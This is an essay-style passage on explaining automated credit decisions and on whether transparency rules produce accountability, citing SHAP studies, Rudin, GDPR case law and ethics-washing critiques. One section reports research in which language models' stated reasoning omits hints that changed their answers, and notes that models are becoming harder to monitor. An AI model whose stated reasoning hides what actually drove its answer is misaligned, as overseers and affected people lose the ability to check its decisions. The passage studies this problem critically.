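*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts think the GDPR requires of explanations, includes an example of a SHAP explanation. The explanation starts from an average risk score of 0.3, then adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about the applicant. The final score is 0.68, which is high enough for a refusal. Another reasonable method could have given different numbers, even though the result looks as definite as a table of points.

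### Two sets of reasons for one refusal

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, so a lender that uses a complex model needs some way to rank the reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example in which two sensible rankings can lead the lender to send an applicant entirely different reasons.

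The model in the example adds 3 to an applicant's risk score for late payments and 2.5 for recent credit inquiries. It adds another 4 only if she has both a short credit history and high use of her credit limit. All four apply to her, so her total is 9.5.

The lender could correct one factor at a time and record how far the score falls. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone removes the whole joint penalty of 4.

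The lender could instead use Shapley values, the game theory idea behind SHAP. It would add the factors one by one and average each factor's effect over every possible order. The joint penalty appears only when the later of the two joint factors is added. Each is the later one in half of the orders, so each receives 2.

| Factor | Fall in score if the lender corrects only this factor | Shapley value |
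|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 2 |
| High use of credit limit | 4 | 2 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A letter with room for two reasons would list credit history and credit use under the one-at-a-time method, but late payments and inquiries under the Shapley method. Both calculations are correct. The Shapley values add up to 9.5, the applicant's actual total, while the one-at-a-time figures add up to 13.5 because they count the joint penalty twice.

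The choice matters to the applicant. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a total above 6, and its record of her credit use is wrong. Correcting the record would lower her total to 5.5 and get her the loan, but the Shapley letter would give her no reason to check that record. The one-at-a-time method has a weakness too. If an applicant has two problems and the model imposes a single penalty for having either or both, correcting only one changes nothing, so the method gives neither problem any weight.

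### The choice of comparison

The main reason can also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, even when the score comes from a table of points. Compared with someone who has neither disadvantage, Dana loses 50 points for the phone bill and 30 for part-time work, so the bill is the main reason.

Suppose the bank instead compares Dana with borrowers who only just passed, 60% of whom also have an unpaid bill and 10% of whom work part-time. On average, this group loses 30 points for bills and 3 for part-time work. The bill then accounts for only 20 points of the gap between Dana's score and the group's average, and part-time work accounts for 27. If Dana has the table, she can still see both deductions. If she has only a letter giving the main reason, the reason she sees depends on which group the bank chose for the comparison.

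Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured this effect on simulated credit records, using a model made of many decision trees. They compared each refused applicant with two groups of people who had narrowly passed: a broad sample, and those the model treated as most similar to the applicant. Switching from the first group to the second changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of the applicants.

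One of these applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. The figures below show how much each factor contributed to the gap between her score and each group's scores.

| Comparison group | Late payments | Use of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Broad sample of people who just passed | +1.87 | −0.07 |
| Similar people who just passed | +0.61 | +1.14 |

Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, so late payments explained less of the difference. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. The 32% figure is more informative about applicants in general, although it might differ for real credit records.

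The official interpretation of American credit rules requires no single method, according to Shanklin and colleagues, and its examples include comparisons with people at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. They argue that the purpose of the letter can narrow the options. An applicant wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, so comparing her with people close to the cut-off is more useful than comparing her with ideal borrowers. They found no similar answer for joint penalties, because dividing the penalty fairly and pointing the applicant to the most useful correction can require different letters.

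### How often explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first large study of how explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen such disagreements. The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets, including criminal records from COMPAS and German loan applications.

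For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, which means that factors near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more about a model that classified news articles. For most pairs, fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words had the same rank in both lists.

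The methods sometimes agreed. When Krishna and colleagues applied LIME and a version of SHAP to an image classifier, the two shared 95% of their most important image regions. Some disagreement is harmless, since two methods may measure different things and both be right, but practitioners had no good way of telling when this was so. In 86% of responses to a later survey, participants either relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement.

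Newer research has found that even a single method can give different explanations of the same prediction. SHAP usually compares a person with a random sample of other people, so its results can change from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it five times for each person while keeping the model fixed. On one large credit dataset, the leading factor for a neural network's prediction differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A better sampling method reduced this to 32.0%.

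The instability depends on the data. On two smaller datasets, one on German loans and one on diabetes, the factor that usually ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. But a confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation, so a bank could not assume that its most confident refusals were also the easiest to explain.

A lender could get the same answer each time by always using the same sample, but that answer might not be a good one. Hwang and colleagues tested a method that replaces the sample with a small summary of the data. Its results varied much less between runs, but its rankings often differed from those based on the full data. They recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This can be slow, since one run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

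*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of a model's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when those inputs are strongly correlated. In Taiwanese credit card data, for example, one month's bill is a close substitute for the next month's, so there is little basis for ranking one above the other. A lender could avoid some of this problem by grouping the bills into a single reason. The paper also found stable rankings in some datasets with correlated inputs.

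Another proposal, described in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), is to train models so that different explanation methods agree more often. A bank would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### When the explainer and the applicant want different things

A developer who gets two different explanations for the same error can investigate both, but Dana will probably see only the one her bank sends. In 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Bordt, Finck and colleagues based their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this difference. They call a situation cooperative when everyone wants the most informative explanation, as when engineers are looking for a fault, and adversarial when interests conflict, as when a bank has to explain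 a refusal to someone who may challenge it.

The argument has three steps. First, a complex model's decision has no single true reason that an explanation method could uncover. Second, a bank therefore has to choose the method, its settings, the comparison data and the model itself, and each choice can change the explanation. Third, a bank that expects a challenge has an incentive to choose whatever is hardest to contest, and it can do so without stating anything false.

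Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person in the German loan data. In Dana's case, either of two changes would have got her the loan. Under the table of points, she would have reached 620 without the unpaid bill and exactly the required 600 with a full-time job. The bank could tell her only about the job and still be truthful, but she would then have no reason to look for the wrongly recorded bill.

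The bank can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. In a test on diabetes data, Bordt and colleagues compared two types of model that made the same prediction in 94% of cases. The explanations could still differ considerably for people who received the same prediction from both. If the bank had two models that were about equally accurate, an outside examiner would find it hard to argue that it should have used the other one.

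They also doubt that checking the explanations would help much. An examiner has to be able to run the model to see whether an explanation matches it, and could then test the model for discrimination directly, without the explanation.

This argument is strong for detecting discrimination but weaker for helping individuals, since an examiner may never open Dana's file. A counterfactual explanation also stays true whatever the bank's motive for choosing it, and Dana could hold the bank to it by making the change and applying again. A regulator could further limit the bank's choice of explanation by fixing the method and comparison group in advance, or by requiring the bank to list every recorded fact that would have changed the result if it alone had been different. None of this would help if the bank could freely choose between models with different explanations.

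Later work has mostly refined the criticism. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) adds that a company could connect the explanation method to a fairer-looking model than the one that makes the decisions, so the explanations would accurately describe the wrong model. Shanklin and colleagues accept that methods conflict but not that accuracy is therefore meaningless. They think a general demand for accurate explanations is incomplete until someone specifies which claim the explanation is supposed to express, and that whoever chooses a method should publish and justify the choice.

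### The case for simpler models

If post-hoc explanations are unreliable, an organisation could use a model that does not need them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for this. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because a perfect match would make the complex model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people may not know which one.

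An explanation that predicts a model's results well can still misdescribe how the model reached them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American crime data, so an explanation method might attribute a defendant's high score to his race even if the model used only his age and record. Rudin suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, although people often defend complex models as more accurate. She says that for structured data, such as income, age and payment history, there is often no significant difference in accuracy between complex and interpretable models. In her main example, a model with three simple rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did.

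COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each had an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. A defendant could check a three-rule model by hand and notice if the court had used the wrong age.

Rudin also gives evidence that readable models can help their developers improve accuracy. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting problems in the data. She argues that companies may still prefer complex models because they can charge for secret predictions, while customers could use a simple published rule for free.

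One main objection to simple models is that some tasks seem to need complex ones. Rudin herself accepts that deep learning brought large gains in analysing images, so the case for simple models is stronger for credit scores than for medical scans. The other is that readable models do not always help their users. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, which found that supposedly interpretable models can make people less able to notice and correct mistakes. Bordt and colleagues expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict.

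Although the technology has changed, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still describes Rudin's distinction between readable models and explained ones as the one that organises the field. Dana's bank could easily follow Rudin's advice, because lenders have long used scorecards. If a lender chooses a complex model instead, an explainability principle gives applicants a reason to ask how much more accurate it is.

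### Where explanations help, and how far practitioners trust them

Explanations are more useful when the recipient can test them. If SHAP indicates that an image model relies on the background of a photograph, a developer can change the background and see whether the prediction changes. If the explanation was wrong, the developer loses some time. Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods are useful for finding faults, scientific discovery and other tasks where everyone shares the same goal.

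Practitioners mostly use explanations to find faults in their models and make them more accurate. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, surveyed 52 people who worked on AI transparency and interviewed seven more. This was the participants' main motivation, and they paid less attention to helping the people whom the models affected.

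None of the 19 people who answered a question about methods for interpreting models fully trusted the results. Twelve distrusted them, and seven were sceptical or unsure. Some had seen tools produce wrong or misleading explanations. Others said that experts in fields such as medicine often did not admit when they could not understand an explanation, so developers never learned that it had failed.

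Nineteen people are too few to represent the profession, and those who completed a 48-question survey may have had stronger views than most. The finding is still notable because all the participants worked on transparency and had some reason to want the tools to succeed. A developer who distrusts an explanation can still use it as a clue, but an applicant who receives it as the official reason for a refusal usually has no way to test it.

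### Why a language model's reasoning may not explain its answer

Language models seem to be an easier solution because they can write out their reasoning in ordinary words. A bank could have one assess Dana's application and state its reasons. This would appear to fulfil the technology company Tieto's promise of systems that can explain themselves.

But the model also generates the written reasoning, which need not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Dana's postcode might influence the refusal even though the model writes a convincing paragraph about her income. People do something similar when they justify a decision they have already made.

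Researchers test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by giving the model a hint and checking whether it mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, a reader of the explanation would not have known that the hint mattered, although newer models may perform differently.

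Planted hints are artificial, so other researchers have looked for the problem in ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two opposite questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the stated reasoning produced the "yes". Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

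Another test is to change the reasoning itself. In its review of earlier work, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the written steps. The review also reports that faithfulness varies with the model and the task, and that the reasoning a model writes before it answers may be more faithful than the answer users see. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also examines this gap between reasoning and answers. A company that shows customers only the final answer may therefore leave out the more informative part.

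Written reasoning can still be useful evidence, because if a problem is too hard for a model to solve without intermediate steps, the steps it writes down are likely to matter to the answer. This evidence may be getting weaker, since the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A bank that used a language model would have to test whether the stated reasons affected the decision, for instance by changing Dana's income and checking whether the decision changed.

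### What a court requires of an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. This right would cover Dana's refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the leading interpretation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract.

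A credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that a customer could not afford a contract costing €10 a month, and she was refused it. Yet the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and cited trade secrets when it declined to tell her more. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the city authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because they thought the company had already done enough. Another Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to provide.

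The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain, concisely and in plain language, how it actually used her data, and that the explanation must let her understand which of her data it used. For a credit profile, the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different data would have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the assessment it had described to her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

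An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the customer the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other scores from the same period. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. A company also cannot avoid its duty to explain by arguing that its system is too complicated, even if its own staff cannot interpret the model.

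Trade secrets do not automatically override this right. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Because that decision has to depend on the facts of the case, Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever granting it would reveal a trade secret.

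The judgment deals with some of the problems that Bordt and colleagues identified. A company may not substitute a plausible story for the procedure it actually used, and an authority that receives the protected information is more likely to notice such a substitution. However, the court did not prescribe a method or say which explanation a company should give when several are true. Dana's bank might still argue that telling her about full-time work was enough.

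A simpler right may be more useful to Dana. The court noted that the GDPR gives people a separate right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct. Dana could ask the scoring company for her records and find the phone bill herself, without anyone having to interpret the model.

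## The argument that transparency takes the place of obligations

Critics of AI principles often complain both that nobody can enforce a promise of transparency and that an organisation could keep such a promise in full and still treat people badly, because transparency does not restrict its conduct. A legislature can make the promise enforceable by turning it into a legal duty, as the European Union did when it required providers to tell people that a chatbot is an AI. That duty would not satisfy anyone who objects to what the chatbot does with people's answers.

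Dana's bank, for example, could obey a law requiring it to explain every refused loan while the scoring company kept deducting points from every part-time worker. To stop that, the law would need a conduct duty, such as a ban on deductions the company cannot justify.

Turning the promise into law would answer some of these complaints but not others. In the journal *AI and Ethics*, Luke Munn argues that AI principles are largely useless because they are meaningless, isolated and toothless. A law with penalties would fix the toothlessness and, if well drafted, the meaninglessness too. Zalnieriute's criticism of "transparency washing" would still apply, since she objects to many binding procedural rules as well as voluntary ones.

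### From disclosure to consequences

An organisation is accountable when it must answer to someone who can judge its conduct and impose consequences. Publishing information does not create that relationship by itself. Five things have to happen:

1. The organisation releases the information.
2. The information is true and complete.
3. Someone understands it.
4. It reaches a person or body with the power to act.
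5. That person or body acts, and the organisation pays a price or changes what it does.

The chain can fail often even if each step usually succeeds. If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed in about a third of cases.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford gave the best-known account of these failures in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They reject the assumption that people who can see a system can therefore understand and govern it, and they describe ten limits of transparency. Several of these limits apply to particular steps of the chain.

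Disclosure can fail because nobody who holds the information has to share it, or because nobody holds all of it. Ananny and Crawford mention data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. Once a fact about someone enters that market, its source is often impossible to trace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that American freedom of information laws do not directly cover the private companies that supply AI to public agencies. Some information should also stay private, since full disclosure can expose vulnerable people to intimidation by the authorities.

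A truthful disclosure can still hide something. An organisation required to share its records can print them all on hundreds of reams of paper so that nobody finds the incriminating page. Information also goes out of date. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* repeats Ananny and Crawford's warning that people who call for transparency tend to assume a system will stay the same while they examine it. Test results published in March may not describe the version a bank uses in September.

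Transparency usually leaves the work of understanding to individuals. To choose a lender by how it scores people, a borrower would have to find each lender's description of its model, interpret it and judge what mattered. The lenders would also have to publish comparable descriptions. Some companies have used public information to make understanding harder. Tobacco companies, for example, drew on published science to keep producing alternative explanations of what their products did to smokers.

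A person might understand everything an organisation discloses and still be unable to act on it. Disclosure needs what Kemper (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, calls a "critical audience", and that audience needs some power over the organisation. A financial regulator has that power, and a consumer group might have it if newspapers report its findings.

Consequences are the last step, and exposure alone produces them only if the organisation fears embarrassment. Ananny and Crawford borrow political scientist Jonathan Fox's distinction between "soft" accountability, in which an organisation must answer for its actions, and "hard" accountability, in which someone can punish it or demand compensation. If misconduct continues after it is exposed, people may become more cynical. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, adds that organisations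 often continue bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them.

These arguments show where the chain can break, but not how often it does. Ananny and Crawford do not recommend secrecy. They propose looking "across" a system, at the people and institutions connected to it, as well as inside the software. An investigator who did this in Dana's case would find the bank's decision to raise its cut-off score, which is not in the scoring company's code.

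### Disclosure rules that did and did not change conduct

Drinking water is one of the clearer successes of disclosure. A 1998 federal rule required American water utilities to give customers a yearly report listing any violations of drinking water standards, and larger utilities had to mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 utilities in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that, among utilities that had to mail the reports, the rule reduced total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

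Most households cannot switch to another water company, so lost customers are unlikely to explain the change. Managers may have expected complaints to local politicians. Transparency also reinforced a conduct duty here instead of replacing it, because the reports covered standards that utilities were already legally required to meet. Customers did not have to decide how much of a contaminant was acceptable, because the law had set the limits and the reports showed whether their utility had complied.

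Reporting of chemical spills in the United States worked less well. *Democratic Transparency in the Platform Society* (Gorwa and Garton Ash, 2020) cites a survey of mandatory disclosure programmes which suggested that companies may have reported as little as a quarter of what they should have. With gaps that large, nobody could tell from the reports whether spills were becoming rarer. The chain broke at the second step, probably because a company that spills a chemical may be the only one to know about it, whereas the water utilities' violations were already in state records.

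Apparent successes of disclosure can also mislead. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades for hygiene. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-related illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced. It also found that admissions fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

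Gorwa and Garton Ash report that a review of 25 years of research found that the effects of transparency were "much less pronounced than conventional wisdom suggests". The water study is therefore better evidence of what disclosure can do under good conditions than of what it usually does. Most AI principles documents don't provide those conditions. They rarely refer to a standard that a reader could check a company against, and the company normally decides what to report.

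### Zalnieriute's case against procedure

Zalnieriute gives the fullest argument that transparency draws attention away from obligations. In *"Transparency-Washing" in the Digital Age* (2021), she traces the prominence of transparency in debates about regulation to the interests of technology companies, and argues that focusing on it distracts people from questions about who holds power and what companies should be allowed to do. A later chapter, *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, extends this argument to audits, impact assessments and other safeguards. "Procedural fetishism" is her term for the belief that such safeguards are enough to restrain power.

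She thinks the belief comes from comparing large technology companies to states. Legal scholars saw that these companies had acquired state-like influence over speech and commerce, and proposed that the companies follow due process as governments do. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, for example, argued for due process in automated credit scoring. But constitutions also forbid governments to do certain things, whatever procedure they follow, so the comparison could also support prohibitions on companies.

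Procedures have the advantage of looking neutral, since people who disagree about fair outcomes can often agree on a fair procedure. Transparency has likewise become "the cultural signifier of neutrality", according to the journal C4eJ's introduction to *Transparency in the Digital Environment* (2021), a conference on the special issue that included Zalnieriute's article.

The best reply is that a disclosure rule need not be neutral. Brandeis wanted disclosure to drive down bankers' commissions. Prohibitions also need procedures. If a law banned unjustified deductions, someone would have to hear the scoring company's defence and decide whether a deduction was justified. Zalnieriute can still fairly object to a procedure with no substantive standard behind it.

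Her next premise is that neutrality lets institutions avoid hard political questions, and her example is courts that review mass surveillance. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights found in 2021 that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. But the court objected to missing safeguards, not to bulk interception itself, so a government could keep the practice if it improved the safeguards.

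Zalnieriute thinks the questions left out of AI policy include environmental damage, mineral extraction and the low pay of people who label data. Hagendorff found that the documents do neglect these subjects. An essay published by CIGI, a Canadian think tank, makes a related argument about social media. Its author supports transparency but suggests that agreement on it can hide a deeper dispute over who should make the rules.

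However, the organisations that wrote these documents might have ignored mineral extraction even if nobody had mentioned transparency, so their neglect of it does not prove that transparency distracted them. A disclosure rule can also draw attention to a neglected subject. The EU's AI Act, as adopted, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much energy the models consume or are likely to have consumed. Zalnieriute could correctly answer that this rule sets no limit on consumption, but legislators would need the figures to set one.

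Finally, Zalnieriute cites psychological research finding that people's sense of justice depends more on how an institution reaches a decision than on the decision itself. She argues that an institution can therefore gain trust, and legitimacy for its policies, by improving its procedures while leaving those policies unchanged. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges this risk in its own scores, listing as a limitation that readers may equate transparency with responsibility.

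People are sometimes right to trust a fair procedure. If a complaints body often rules against a company and the company obeys, its customers have some reason for confidence, because the procedure can change the outcome.

### Her examples from Facebook, Google and IBM

Facebook's Oversight Board best fits the argument about legitimacy. Facebook set up the board to review its decisions to remove or keep posts. Zalnieriute objects that the board rules on individual decisions and not on the company's overall policies, so the public discusses how Facebook handles a post instead of whether its business model is acceptable. She adds that Facebook hoped to avoid regulation and invited its competitors to use the board too. The board can also recommend policy changes, but Facebook does not have to accept them. The board has real power over individual posts, but Zalnieriute's point is that it has none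 over how Facebook profiles people and ranks what they see.

In 2019, Google set up an advisory council to help apply its AI principles. One of the eight members was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Zalnieriute criticises Google for refusing to reveal how it had chosen her. According to the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), another member quit within days, thousands of employees called for James's removal, and Google disbanded the council.

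This case is weaker evidence for Zalnieriute's argument than the Oversight Board is. Google disclosed too little, and a duty to publish its selection criteria would have met the objection. The information it did release had consequences, because employees opposed one of the people named and had enough influence to make the company respond.

Zalnieriute contrasts IBM's public image with its sale of video surveillance technology to police in the Philippines. She says the police used it in President Duterte's war on drugs, which involved extrajudicial killings. IBM said it had intended the technology for legitimate public safety activities. A promise of transparency would not have prevented the sale, so the case illustrates the complaint about conduct well.

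IBM's later behaviour is harder to classify. In June 2020 it told the US Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software (Meyer, 2020). Its chief executive said the company opposed any use inconsistent with its "principles of trust and transparency". The campaign network EDRi wrote to IBM about the decision and, in *IBM's facial recognition*, concluded from the reply that public relations mattered more to the company than fundamental rights. Even so, IBM gave up a product and named transparency among its reasons. If it acted to protect its reputation, then that concern changed its conduct in this case, though IBM remained free to reverse the decision.

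Zalnieriute calls this use of procedure an intentional strategy. Her examples show that companies benefited from procedures and sometimes disclosed selectively, but not what executives intended, which would take internal records or testimony to establish. Her argument about effects does not depend on intent, because well-meaning officials could also spend years designing audits and never consider a ban.

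### When binding law is procedural too

Zalnieriute does not think legal force solves the problem. She relies on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that companies had turned privacy law, including the GDPR, into an internal management task. Lawyers, engineers and compliance staff produced checklists, toolkits and training courses. Judges and regulators tended to accept these as evidence that the company was obeying the law, even though it might be handling personal data much as before.

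She also cites Filippo Lancieri's review of 26 studies of the GDPR and American privacy laws, and reports that none found a meaningful effect on how well people's data was protected. This is a serious finding for anyone who expects a transparency law to work, but it also counts against her own proposals, because the GDPR contains prohibitions as well as procedural rules. Article 9, for example, prohibits processing data on health, religion and several other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. If a law that contains prohibitions had so little measurable effect, weak enforcement may be a better explanation than a preference for procedure, and new prohibitions could fail in the same way.

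Her alternatives include:

- an international treaty that would bind companies directly and limit which personal data they may collect and how they may use it
- bans on manipulative technologies and on some uses of biometric data, such as facial recognition
- breaking up the largest companies, for instance by making Facebook sell WhatsApp and Instagram
- higher taxes on technology companies
- running some digital services as public utilities, under close regulation or public ownership
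- an end to "safe harbours", which are laws that protect companies from liability if they follow a set procedure

One objection to the treaty is that international law binds only states. Zalnieriute replies that international law has dealt with companies from the start. Hugo Grotius, often regarded as the founder of modern international law, was counsel to the Dutch East India Company and argued that the law of nations placed public bodies and private companies in the same category. This history shows that such obligations are conceivable, but not that governments will agree to them. Zalnieriute acknowledges that attempts at the United Nations to bind corporations have met enormous resistance for decades.

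She sees the AI Act's list of banned systems and the limits on facial recognition in several American cities as early signs of the approach she wants. These measures go further than most disclosure rules, but they also depend on information, because an inspector cannot enforce a ban without being able to find out which systems a police force uses.

The most important reply to her argument as a whole is that regulators need information. To set a standard for credit scoring, a regulator would have to know how the models treat different groups, and it would have to keep checking them to enforce the standard. Breaking up a company requires evidence about its market. The companies hold most of this information. Brookings' *Transparency is essential* defends disclosure rules for social media on the ground that "without transparency, no other regulatory measures will be effective".

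That reply supports some kinds of transparency much more than others. A regulator needs test results, records and access to the system, and may receive them in confidence. It gains little from a general promise to be open or a label on a chatbot. The reply also holds only if someone uses the information. Brookings itself calls for a dedicated agency that can write detailed rules, impose fines and obtain injunctions, which is far more than most principles documents propose.

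### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

The criticism of transparency grew out of a broader criticism of "ethics washing", which means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. In March 2019 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger defined the term more narrowly in slides for an event at the European Parliament, as organising and cultivating ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019).

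Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. In one of his examples, which DataEthics quotes in *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation*, a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly described the company as ethical during a 2018 panel discussion. When she was asked to account for the health data of 1.6 million people, which DeepMind had received without a legal basis, she blamed the British government, according to Wagner. The law already covered this conduct, so the example shows ethical language used to deflect responsibility for an existing duty more than to prevent a new one.

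Metzinger based his charge on what he had seen as a member of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, report his account. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included:

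- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring citizens by their behaviour
- identifying people automatically by facial recognition
- AI systems that conceal what they are

Metzinger says industry members pressed to remove the term. The final text contained neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and referred instead to "concerns" and to "tensions" between principles that organisations should weigh against each other. Industry held half of the 52 seats, with 23 members from companies and three from industry associations. Four members were experts in ethics.

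Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, supported the account. She said the head of Digitaleurope, an industry association, was among those who had wanted the term removed. Digitaleurope declined to comment. Häggström (2019) shared Metzinger's disappointment, but he was not a neutral witness because he had helped Metzinger draft some of the rejected passages.

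Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in a newspaper article, parts of which are reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In the same article, he also called them the best in the world on the subject.

Binding law later covered much of the list. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition in public places. Under Article 50(1), a chatbot may not conceal that it is an AI. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons because it does not apply to military systems. Its preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines, so those voluntary guidelines had at least some connection with the binding law.

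This history supports the reply that soft law can prepare the way for hard law, but it does not refute Metzinger. For almost six years, from the publication of the guidelines in April 2019 until the first bans applied in February 2025, companies had guidance on weighing up tensions but faced no AI-specific ban. Perhaps legislators would have needed most of that time anyway, to study the technology and reach agreement among 27 countries. But Klöver and Fanta describe one definite delay, in November 2018, when the expert group suspended its discussion of possible laws because it feared the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time.

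Brent Mittelstadt (2019) explains in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* why voluntary texts are likely to need legal support. Many AI principles resemble those of medical ethics, but he argues that AI development lacks four things that make the medical principles work. Doctors share the aim of serving their patients' interests, while developers may have to put their employer ahead of the people their systems affect. Medicine's norms have become detailed over its long history as a profession. Medicine also has proven methods for putting principles into practice, and doctors who break the rules can face lawsuits or lose the right to practise.

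Mittelstadt's argument weakens Basl and colleagues' hope that organisations can make transparency specific, as medicine did with informed consent. A bank could copy medicine's method, but not the duty of loyalty that leads a doctor to mention an inconvenient risk. However, the argument mainly concerns enforcement and incentives, which legislators can change. They could license the people who build high-risk systems or make them legally responsible to those affected.

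Some critics go further and treat talk of ethics as worthless. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, accepts that companies have used the word "ethics" to support self-regulation, but warns against trivialising moral philosophy in response. Her warning matters for Zalnieriute's proposals, because anyone who wants to ban a use of AI has to explain why it is wrong. Metzinger's red lines were a product of ethical debate. In a later paper, Wagner and a co-author argue that the danger of misuse depends on how an ethical initiative relates to existing law and institutions.

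### What would prove substitution

Transparency promises often exist alongside weak conduct duties, but this does not show that the promises replaced stronger duties, since a country might have had weak ones anyway. To show substitution, researchers would need evidence that the country would have adopted more or stricter duties without the transparency measure.

| Where to look | Evidence of substitution | Evidence against it |
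|---|---|---|
| Drafts and negotiating records | Legislators drop a conduct duty in exchange for disclosure | Both survive, or the duty falls for unrelated reasons |
| Legal defences | A company escapes liability for a practice by disclosing it | Disclosure gives no protection against other claims |
| Similar countries over time | Those with early disclosure rules adopt fewer conduct duties later | Those countries adopt more, using what they learned |
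| Public opinion | People who learn of a transparency initiative become less willing to support regulation | Their support stays the same or rises |

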